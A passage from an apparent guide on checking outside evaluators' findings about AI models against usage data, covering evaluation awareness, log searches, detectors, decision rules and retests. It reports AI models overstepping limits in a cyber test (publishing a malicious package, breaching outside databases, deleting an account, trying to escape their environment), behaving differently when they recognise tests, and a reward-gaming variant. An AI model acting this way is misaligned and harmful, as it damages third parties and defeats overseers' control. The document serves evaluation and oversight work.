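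The method can miss failures because it generates only one reply per conversation, and because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Agents that use many tools are harder to test this way, since replaying their work could do real damage. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, the researchers had a second model imitate the tools' responses, giving it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and other aids. A GPT-5.4 judge mistook the imitation for the real run 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. These findings come from OpenAI staff, who tested their own company's models and used its models as graders. Outsiders lack the logs to repeat the work.

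Outsiders can make similar predictions from public chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), the OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll tested this with WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real traffic. The predictions were wrong by a factor of about three on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure linked to agents' work than for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled chats had two user messages or fewer, which helps explain why they predicted little about long tasks.

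An outside evaluator could therefore use public chats to tell a provider roughly how common an ordinary chat failure is, but should not do this for an agent. The letting agencies' supplier is better placed than any outsider because, with the agencies' permission, it could replay a few thousand of its own conversations through each new build and have housing advisers mark the notice periods.

### When the model recognises the test

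A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave differently from how it does in use. Researchers have measured this evaluation awareness mainly by asking a model whether a conversation looks like a test, or by counting how often it mentions the possibility in its reasoning.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, directly tested whether models can tell tests from real use. It asked 12 models up to five questions about each of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means always telling them apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

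The model that had written a real conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversation looked, and every judge found conversations from one Claude model the most natural. Li and colleagues correct for this. They also treat their scores as an upper bound on models' ability to recognise tests unprompted, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so otherwise. This holds only if the model answers honestly. The benchmark does not measure whether models act on their suspicions when nobody asks.

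Counting mentions in a model's reasoning gives a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without writing it down. Williams and colleagues measured both for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on its own transcripts:

| Source of the transcript | Judged a test when asked | Reasoning showed awareness of an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Replies simulated from real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% |
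| Tests for scheming (covertly working against people's wishes) | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% |

Almost every conventional test was recognisable as a test, while tests built from real conversations looked about as natural as real traffic. How often models say in their reasoning that they are being tested also depends heavily on the test. The appendix to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports rates below 5% for 11 of 15 models. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model did this so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

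OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of some alignment tests. The direction of the effect is hard to predict. A model may behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it concludes that its actions have no consequences. A provider therefore cannot correct a finding by adding a standard margin.

The organisation deploying a model can ask the evaluator how often the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and for separate results from the runs where it did and did not. A large difference is a warning that the model may behave differently in use, but not proof, since the more suspicious runs may also have involved more artificial tasks. Test awareness matters most for findings about conduct, such as deception or unsanctioned attacks. It matters less for factual errors. For example, an assistant whose documents contain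 an outdated notice period will probably get the period wrong whether or not it suspects a test.

### The Claude incidents

The incidents that led Anthropic to pause outside cyber testing show that a test can reveal a lot about how a model behaves but little about how often it behaves that way. In each incident, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the real internet open.

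According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's, downloaded user records and deleted an account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried and failed to abort its task, then broke into a third party's machine. An internal research model also attacked outside systems but stopped once it concluded they were real.

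Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning regularly referred to a simulation, but later withdrew that reading. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. The model had done so about 1% of the time during the run. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it mention the possibility more often but did not significantly change its actions. Only an unambiguous statement stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. A provider that receives a similar finding should test the model's explanation of its own conduct before relying on it.

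Anthropic's pre-release checks had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cyber exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

Two available figures bear on how often the released models would do this in use, and they differ by a factor of nearly 20,000. In its first review, Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It then built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%.

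Neither figure measures how often the behaviour happens in use. The 141,006 runs mixed many models and tasks, and probably most of them gave the model no reason to leave its target. The automated search also missed some transcripts, including that of the Opus 4.6 incident, which Anthropic found only in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity. In the simulated version, an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the models that misbehaved had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. The 82% has a sampling error of only about six points, but it applies to a situation that may almost never arise.

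To estimate the rate of this behaviour in use, Anthropic would need to know how often a customer's agent faces an impossible task, unclear permissions and open internet access at the same time, and it acknowledges that it doesn't. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack, and expects the filters on released products to add protection. Both points are reasonable, but Mythos 5 tried to break out of its permitted environment in about 60% of runs in simulated software and data-engineering tasks unrelated to hacking, which is evidence against the first.

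### What an outside finding can establish

A finding can show, at most, that a behaviour occurs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. These incidents show that the problem occurs at several companies, but they cannot show how common it is without a count of the agents' successful and uneventful runs.

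A finding can also set a lower bound on what a system can do. If a tester gets working instructions out of the assistant in six hours, an attacker with equal skill and access can too, and a more skilled one may need less time. The finding does not set a lower bound on frequency. The rate in use could be a tenth of the 5% found in the 400-request test if the evaluator wrote unusually clever requests.

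When test conditions are fixed, findings can show whether a change is for better or worse. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 in the simulated hacking exercise (33% against 82%) and tried to leave its permitted environment less often (0% against 59%), which is decent evidence of improvement. But other comparisons can reverse depending on the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise (27%) but tried to leave its environment more often (70%). A provider should therefore record which scenario got better or worse and avoid calling a whole model "safer" based on one scenario.

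Only evidence from use can show how often a behaviour occurs there, because a test can't show what share of customers encounter the conditions it creates. Harm needs separate evidence, because the same behaviour can be more or less harmful depending on who is involved. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines that installed Mythos 5's package belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. The same conduct would have done much more damage if ordinary developers had installed the package first. Likewise, the 100 daily successes in the estimate could come from students who never act on the answer and one person who does.

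The absence of a behaviour is the hardest thing to establish. If an evaluator sends 400 requests and none succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3 divided by 400, or 0.75%. In the estimate above, that still allows up to 15 successes a day, even if real requests are exactly like the test ones. To bring the limit down to one a day, the evaluator would need 6,000 requests with no successes.

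A clean test result is more convincing when the test also includes a model that should fail. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its eight released models carried it out. A variant that Anthropic had trained to game its rewards did so in 38% of runs, so the test could detect the behaviour. The record of such a result should give the number of attempts, the upper limit, the outcome for the model expected to fail, and the conditions that were not tested.

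## Checking findings against usage data

The estimate of 100 successes among 20 million daily conversations is a prediction that the provider can test against its records. The provider can search past logs for the same behaviour, set up a detector for new cases, and ask deployers what their records show.

### Searching past logs

Providers often delete conversations on a schedule, so the owner of the case should first pause deletion of relevant logs, as far as the law and customers' contracts allow. The search should go back at least to the release of the tested version. It should look for the prohibited content in the answers as well as the evaluator's wording in the requests, because customers who got the same help probably asked for it in different words.

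A large search usually needs a quick first pass and a careful second one. Anthropic's review of its cyber tests is an example, although it covered test runs and not customers' conversations. Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. The first scan relied on an AI agent to search and missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts, starting with a simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that this scan flagged.

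The second search found all four known incidents again. Four cases make this a weak check, because a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. A provider can run the same kind of check by adding the evaluator's successful transcripts to the logs and seeing whether the search finds them.

In a letter posted by the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026), lawmakers complained that the earliest incident they knew of had gone undetected for roughly three months. They saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. The fourth incident, from January, took about seven months to surface. A provider that hears of a competitor's failure should therefore search its own logs without waiting for a finding about its own product.

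A log search can miss a problem if the system was not recording flags. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) describes such a case. For 11 months, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 people gave feedback on Claude. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of flags. Anyone who had counted flags on those platforms would have found none and might have taken that as a sign that nothing was wrong.

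When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attack exercises, leaving 62 others. About 95% of the flags therefore came from testing. A provider should separate testers' accounts from the rest before counting flags, or it may mistake the evaluator's attacks for misuse by customers.

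### Why random review cannot replace outside tests

A provider might prefer to have staff read a random sample of conversations, which needs no evaluator and no detector. For rare failures, this almost never works. At 100 successes in 20 million conversations, the rate is 5 in a million, so a review of 10,000 conversations expects:

10,000 × 0.000005 = 0.05 cases

The reviewers would find nothing about 95% of the time. That result would prove little, because finding no cases in 10,000 conversations puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3 in 10,000. Across 20 million conversations, that limit is 6,000 successes a day, or 60 times the real number. The reviewers would need to read about 600,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

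Automated review of much larger samples helps, but it also has a lower limit on the rates it can measure. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and it still considers attack tests necessary for rarer failures. The behaviour in the example occurs in one in 200,000 conversations. Most conversations contain several messages, so its rate per message is probably below that limit.

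Outside testers avoid this problem by creating the conditions for the failure. They triggered it 20 times in 400 requests, whereas a random sample would need about 4 million conversations to contain as many cases.

Random review works well for common faults. If the letting agencies' assistant gave an outdated notice period in 5% of its answers about notice, a random sample of 100 of those answers would include at least one error 99% of the time. The supplier should draw the sample only from answers about notice, because most conversations are about other subjects.

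### Setting up a detector

A detector is a filter or an AI model that checks new conversations for the behaviour in the finding. The simplest kind matches known material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 child-safety reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such reports. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against digital fingerprints of known abuse material, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued material. A detector that matched the evaluator's 20 successful requests word for word would likewise be accurate and need little computation, but it would miss reworded versions, so the provider usually needs a classifier too.

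Classifiers raise false alarms, which can swamp the real cases when a behaviour is rare. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of whether AI judges can detect hidden manipulation in models' answers, uses this formula for precision, the share of flags that are correct:

precision = (catch rate × prevalence) / [catch rate × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of conversations that contain the behaviour. Precision was high when half the test cases contained manipulation but fell sharply when 5% did. Prevalence in the running example is far lower, at 0.0005%. The table assumes a detector that catches 70% of real successes.

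| Conversations checked each day | False-alarm rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 million | 1 in 1,000 | 70 | 20,000 | 0.3% |
| All 20 million | 1 in 100,000 | 70 | 200 | 26% |
| The 2,000 with a request of the tested kind | 1 in 100 | 70 | 19 | 79% |

The last row has the highest false-alarm rate but by far the best precision, because an earlier filter has already removed almost all the irrelevant conversations. The row assumes this filter misses nothing, which the provider also has to check.

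The provider should also decide whether the detector will see the model's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from their AI judge, the average error of their predictions for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Reasoning can also mislead a detector, as Claude Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors. To choose, the provider can run the detector on the evaluator's transcripts with and without the reasoning, which is inexpensive.

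### Calibrating the detector with the evaluator's cases

Staff can remove false alarms by reading the flagged conversations, but that will not tell them how many successes the detector missed. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that the true prevalence of a behaviour cannot be recovered from an AI classifier's labels without some assumption about its error rates. Asking the classifier the same question several times may not help, since it can make the same mistake each time.

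The evaluator's transcripts can supply the missing error rate because the provider already knows that they contain real successes. Suppose the detector flags 14 of the 20:

catch rate = 14 / 20 = 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%

If staff then confirm 70 cases a day in live traffic, the estimated total is:

70 / 0.70 = 100 a day, with a range of about 82 (70 / 0.85) to 146 (70 / 0.48)

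The range accounts only for the uncertainty from having few transcripts, and more transcripts would narrow it. If the detector caught 140 of 200, the estimate would still be 100, but the range would be about 92 to 111. The daily count also varies by chance, so the provider should average it over several weeks.

This assumes that real cases are about as easy to detect as the evaluator's. In the earlier example, 16 of the 20 successes put the question inside a piece of fiction and four asked it directly. Suppose the detector caught 13 of the 16 but only one of the four. If nearly all real successes came from direct questions, the detector would catch closer to 25% of them, and the 70 confirmed cases would imply about 280 a day. The provider should therefore calculate the catch rate for each type of request and read some confirmed cases to see which type is most common.

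It can also look for misses without the evaluator's help by reviewing a random sample of the relevant conversations that the detector didn't flag, which number about 1,900 of 2,000 each day. If 30 of those are successes the detector missed, a sample of 200 should contain about three. This is a much better use of reviewers' time than sampling all traffic.

The provider should keep the transcripts it uses for calibration separate from any it uses to build the detector. Otherwise the detector will do better on the calibration transcripts than on new cases, and the estimate of the daily total will be too low. The provider may also need the evaluator's permission to train a detector on the evaluator's transcripts, since the Code of Practice restricts signatories from training their models on evaluators' inputs and outputs.

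### Asking deployers

Deployers can often see what happened after the model answered. The supplier of the letting agencies' assistant can search its logs for drafts with an outdated notice period, but only the agency that requested a draft knows whether its staff corrected it before a tenant received it.

A vague question, such as whether the agency has noticed any problems, will mostly produce reassurance. The supplier should describe the fault and ask each agency:

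- which build it was using, and on which dates;
- how many answers about notice periods its staff checked;
- how many were wrong;
- whether anyone acted on a wrong answer.

The number of answers checked is easy to overlook. An agency that found no errors in 50 answers could still have an error rate of up to about 6%, and an agency that checked none has provided no evidence. If the finding is a jailbreak, the provider should describe the harmful output but leave out the attack, because a message to hundreds of customers will probably leak.

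### Analysing usage without reading conversations

Log searches and detectors can expose private conversations to the provider's staff. Companies have developed ways to limit this exposure when they study usage. OpenAI, for example, removed identifying details from the conversations in its deployment study and reported only aggregate results.

Anthropic analyzes Claude conversations with a tool called Anthropic Insights, which it introduced in 2024 as Clio. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers set questions about each one, such as what task the person is working on. The tool groups similar answers into clusters, Claude describes each cluster, and the tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Researchers see only the descriptions and counts. The original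 paper, *Clio*, reports that Anthropic used the tool to spot coordinated abuse, watch for unexpected problems during launches, and improve its other monitoring systems.

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, each study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 without seeing any raw conversations. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. People were most likely to do so when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. This is a reason to take evaluation findings about ordinary factual errors seriously.

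Some clusters revealed violations of Anthropic's rules, and the company passes such data to its safeguards team. It also shared most of these clusters with the researchers, but altered or removed those that described how users had got around its safeguards. An outside evaluator would most like to see the altered or removed clusters, but publishing them could help others get around the safeguards.

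Anthropic also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from Clio's clusters. In two weeks they identified nobody, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Such checks are worthwhile because *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack designed to extract private information from Clio's summaries.

The privacy protections make the tool a poor way to check a finding about rare behaviour. At 5 successes per million conversations, a sample of 250,000 would contain about one. *CLIOPATRA* gives the example of dropping clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. With that minimum, the sample would need at least 10 million conversations for the successes to form their own cluster. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which will protect users better but hide more rare behaviour.

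Clusters can also exaggerate harm. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however minor. Anthropic warns that a correct answer without caveats may be labeled "overconfidence". It strongly recommends against using clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead. A provider can use clusters to find harms to investigate, then build a detector to count how often they occur.

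#### What the provider cannot see

Anthropic's pilot covered people on its Free, Pro and Max plans but no Team, Enterprise or API customers. OpenAI's study included only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. People who refuse may use ChatGPT differently, such as for more sensitive matters, so a failure could be more common among them.

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their inputs and outputs, so a log search will miss these customers' usage. If the contract permits, the provider can run its detector while the model is answering and keep only a count of the flags.

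Once someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computers, its maker normally receives no usage data. The maker has to rely on outside tests, public reports and whatever data hosting companies are willing to share. When a deployer builds a model into its own system, the provider may see each request to the model but not the documents, filters and human checks around it.

The provider should state what share of use its search covered. If 40% of conversations come from customers whose logs it cannot search, an estimate of 100 successes a day covers only the other 60%. Scaling that estimate to all conversations, which gives 167, assumes that both groups behave alike, but business customers and consumers often behave differently.

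### The AI Office's view of usage analysis

Signatories of the Code of Practice discuss its implementation with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce. At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office described how signatories can use usage analysis in the monitoring covered by Measure 3.5. According to Maiziere (2026) in *Dispatch from Brussels*, a newsletter from the British trade association techUK, the Office reasoned that evidence of how people use a model, and how it behaves in use, complements pre-release evaluation but does not replace it. This evidence feeds into several stages of systemic risk assessment. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) gives a similar account.

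Digital Magazin (2026), a German outlet that dates the AI Office's own report to 3 August, goes further. It concludes that a provider that tests only once no longer meets the Commission's expectations. That is a reasonable reading of the Code, whose signatories had already committed to monitoring after release, but the other two accounts describe what usage analysis can contribute and mention no new duty.

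For a signatory, outside findings and usage data therefore belong in the same risk assessment. In the running example, the estimate of 100 successes a day is evidence of how likely harm is, and the detector's 70% catch rate of how well a safeguard works.

### When tests and usage data disagree

The test results suggested about 100 successes a day, with a plausible range of 7 to 1,500, so a detector-based estimate of 20 or 500 is consistent with them. The provider can still learn about its customers from either figure. If 2,000 people a day make such requests and 20 succeed, the success rate is 1% instead of the 5% expected from the test, perhaps because customers ask more clumsily than the evaluator did or the app's filters stop some of them. If 500 succeed, a jailbreak may be circulating, and the provider should check whether a few accounts are responsible for most of the cases.

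The provider should track the rate as well as the count. If successes rise from 100 to 150 a day while conversations double to 40 million, more people are getting prohibited help even though a given conversation is less likely to provide it. Similarly, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimated in its case study of chatbots and self-harm that total harm was increasing but use was growing significantly faster.

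#### A finding with no trace in use

If the search finds no cases, the provider should first consider whether the search missed them. Logging may have been off, the detector may not recognize the way customers phrase things, or the cases may be in customer logs that the provider cannot search.

If a full search of past conversations finds no successes, that is strong evidence that they have been rare or absent. Suppose the detector scans all 600 million conversations from the last 30 days and staff confirm no successes. Even if the detector catches only 48% of cases, the real total for the month is probably no more than about six. If staff had instead found no successes in a random sample of 10,000 conversations, there could still have been up to 6,000 a day. The evaluator's finding is still true, but the conditions the evaluator created have rarely or never arisen in use.

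When a finding doesn't appear in usage data, the right response depends on the potential harm. If an assistant fails a puzzle that no customer asks, the fix can wait. If a jailbreak produces dangerous instructions, the provider should treat the safeguard as broken and keep the detector running. The lack of victims so far is weak evidence that no one will be harmed next month, especially once the evaluator publishes the finding.

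To assess the gap in its biological filters, Anthropic's staff read the 62 remaining transcripts and a random 30 from the attack exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. It also concluded that it was more likely to have similar problems it did not know about, which is the right conclusion because this failure raised no flags.

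#### Harm in use that no evaluator found

Real use can also reveal problems that testers missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, which found that models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyberattacks to a network of fake dating apps. The company says these were its most notable cases, not typical misuse, so they cannot show how common such operations are.

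Any evaluator would have difficulty finding some of this harm. A request to write a friendly dating profile looks harmless in a test, and an investigator may see the fraud only after connecting hundreds of such requests from the same accounts. Other harm leaves little trace even in the logs. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that some harms are too diffuse, private or personal for people to report, and that measuring them requires population surveys as well as data from providers.

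When usage data reveals a harm that an external evaluation did not find, the evaluation was not necessarily wrong. An evaluator who tested for cyberattacks and found none may have been right about cyberattacks. The provider should check whether the harm involved a version, tool or kind of user that the evaluator never tested. If it did, the clean result covered less than the provider had assumed. If the evaluator did test the same conditions, the failure may have been too rare to appear in the number of attempts made, or the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the test.

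Either way, the provider should turn the case into a test, remove any personal details, and give it to the evaluator for the next round. After the Claude incidents, Anthropic similarly expanded its pre-release checks to include a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The provider should also search for the same harm in its other products and versions, because there have usually been earlier cases that nobody noticed.

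## Deciding, correcting and retesting

A provider that has reproduced a finding and checked it against usage data still has to decide how much to disrupt its product. It should write the rule for that decision before it receives any findings, because afterwards the people deciding may include someone who wants to avoid delaying an upcoming launch.

### A decision rule

The rule can use severity and reach, which the provider estimated during triage, together with confidence, meaning how strong the evidence is that the flaw exists in the live product. Depending on these, the provider can:

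- log the finding, which means changing nothing for now but setting a date to review it;
- fix the model, its instructions or a filter;
- restrict access by making the narrowest change that stops the harm, such as turning off one tool, portal or topic;
- withdraw the version, usually by going back to an earlier one;
- carry out a fresh risk assessment, which asks whether the product as a whole is still safe enough to offer.

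The deadlines in this example are illustrative, and a company that supplies hospitals would want shorter ones.

| Worst plausible harm | Reported but not reproduced | Reproduced on the live version | Reproduced and found in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: an error that users can easily put right | Log | Log, review in 90 days | Fix within 60 days |
| Moderate: lost money or other recoverable harm | Try to reproduce within 5 days | Fix within 30 days | Fix within 7 days and warn deployers |
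| Serious: grave injury, or exposure of sensitive data | Try to reproduce within 1 day | Fix or restrict access within 1 day | Restrict access at once, fresh risk assessment |
| Extreme: deaths on a large scale | Restrict access while reproducing | Restrict access at once, withdraw if that fails, fresh risk assessment | Withdraw, fresh risk assessment |

A flaw that affects more than 10% of users moves down one row. A flaw with a published working attack also moves down one row, because its reach can grow quickly. Low reach never moves a finding up. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must also follow its triggers for updating a Model Report, regardless of their own rule.

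Applied to some of the findings in earlier sections, the rule gives these results:

| Finding | Severity | Reach | Confidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot names a former prime minister as the current one | Minor | Under 10% | Found in use | Fix within 60 days |
| Letting agencies' assistant quotes an outdated notice period | Moderate | Every agency, so treat as serious | Reproduced | Fix within 1 day, or stop the assistant from answering questions about notice |
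| A trick extracts tenants' bank details through a little-used portal | Serious | Under 1% | Reproduced | Fix within 1 day, or switch off the portal |
| Assistant gives prohibited help about 100 times a day | Serious | Under 1% | Found in use | Tighten the filter for such requests at once, fresh risk assessment |
| Evaluator reports a jailbreak that yields weapons instructions | Extreme | Unknown | Not reproduced | Restrict access while reproducing |

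### What a wrong decision costs

Suppose that restricting access costs C. If the finding is true, leaving the flaw alone while the provider investigates will cause harm worth L. If p is the probability that the finding is true, restricting access is cheaper on average when:

p × L > C, or p > C / L

A provider can act on weaker evidence when the restriction is narrower. Suppose a week of leaking bank details would cost tenants and the firm £200,000. Switching off the little-used portal for that week costs £2,000, so it is worthwhile if the report has more than a 1% chance of being right. Switching off the whole assistant costs £100,000, so the chance would need to be more than 50%.

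The formula assumes that the restriction prevents all the harm and that someone can put a price on that harm. Nobody can credibly do so for large-scale deaths, so the bottom row of the rule does not require proof.

Reacting to a false alarm costs the provider money and takes a useful service away from its customers. For example, if the provider used the detector that raises 20,000 false alarms a day to block answers, about 20,000 people a day would lose an answer they were entitled to. Withdrawing a version can also do damage, because the previous version may contain flaws that the current one fixed. The provider should test the old version before switching back.

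Failing to react to a real flaw mostly harms other people, and the provider may never hear about it. The harm from a false alarm is immediate and visible, so a provider that decides case by case will probably wait too often.

Written rules at the largest companies leave a lot of room for discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 AI companies' published policies for handling catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may act more decisively than its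 policy suggests. Some policies may also have improved since.

Companies can reasonably argue for vague wording because nobody can foresee every kind of finding. A provider can keep that flexibility by letting a named executive depart from the rule if the executive records the reason. The provider should also record changes to the rule itself and the reasons for them. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time, and without such a record, outsiders would struggle to tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

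### Retesting after a fix

In the 400-request example, the evaluator discloses the 20 successful requests and the provider patches the assistant. In September the evaluator sends the same 400 requests again, along with 400 new ones of the same kind.

| Version and date | Successes on the same 400 | Successes on 400 fresh requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original, May | 20 (5%) | Not run |
| Patched, September | 9 (2.25%) | 18 (4.5%) |

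The success rate has fallen by more than half on the original requests but is almost the same as in May on new ones, so the fix probably covered the known cases and left the weakness in place.

The patch may have helped a little, since the 95% interval for the change from May's 5% to September's 4.5% runs from a fall of 3.4 percentage points to a rise of 2.4. The fresh requests may also have been harder for the assistant to refuse than the originals. The evaluator can check this by sending the fresh requests to the original version. If about 18 succeed there too, the patch did nothing for new requests. If 36 succeed, the patch halved the rate and the provider's approach was working.

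A full retest has several parts:

1. Confirm that the patched version is live on every route, including the app, the API and any deployers' products.
2. Send each of the 20 successful requests about 30 times, since one refusal is weak evidence that a request has stopped working.
3. Rerun all 400 and look for requests that the original version refused and the patched one answers.
4. Have the evaluator send fresh requests to both versions.
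5. Send harmless requests that resemble the prohibited ones. If refusals rise from 10 in 400 to 90, the patch works partly by turning away legitimate customers.
6. Compare the number of confirmed cases in use before and after the patch.

The provider has to recalibrate its detector for the last step because people reword requests that stop working. Suppose confirmed cases fall from 70 to 10 a day. If the detector still catches 70% of cases, about 14 a day remain, but if it now catches only 30%, about 33 a day remain. The provider can measure the new catch rate using transcripts from the 18 fresh requests that succeeded.

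The provider and evaluator should agree on a pass mark before the retest. For example, they could require the upper 95% limit on the success rate on fresh requests to be below 2%. With 400 fresh requests, this allows at most two successes, and a patch that had cut the true rate to 0.5% would pass only about two-thirds of the time. With 1,000, it allows up to 11 successes, and the same patch would almost always pass.

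If the retest fails, the provider can use the 18 new successes to see what needs fixing. In 16 of the 20 successes in May, the question was set inside a piece of fiction. If the same is true of most of the September successes, the engineers should work on how the assistant handles fiction, because adding 18 more examples to a list would probably lead to another failed retest.

An evaluator can also check whether a patch is too narrow by giving the provider only ten of the 20 successful requests and keeping the other ten for the retest. If the patch blocks nine of the disclosed requests but only three of the withheld ones, it is too narrow. This method suits findings of moderate severity. If a finding is dangerous, the evaluator should disclose every successful request and write new ones for the retest.

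### Face analysis services

The best-known study of how companies respond to a repeated outside test concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (February 2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested services from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the maker of Face++, on photographs of members of parliament. The photographs had a more even mix of sexes and skin tones than most test sets of the time. All three services did worst on darker-skinned women. The companies had received the paper, with the company names removed, in December 2017, which gave them some weeks to respond before publication.

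Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original had not named. In the table, the gap is the difference between a service's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

| Service | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
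| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. A year after the audit, Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, had error rates similar to those of the named companies before the audit.

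This is decent evidence that naming companies speeds up repairs. If the whole field had been improving, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. But nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have started from a worse position and made just as much progress. There were also only two of them, and Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit and Amazon because police were using its product. Companies that sell to police may handle criticism differently from others.

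The named companies could also have tuned their products to the test. They did not have the photographs, but the paper contained enough information to build a similar set. IBM built one and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the re-audit found 16.97%. The rates differed mainly because IBM counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. A provider that checks its own fix should therefore use the evaluator's scoring rules, or report results under both its own rules and the evaluator's.

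The improvement was also limited to the audited task. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms, mostly on other tasks. When algorithms had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

### The Epic sepsis model

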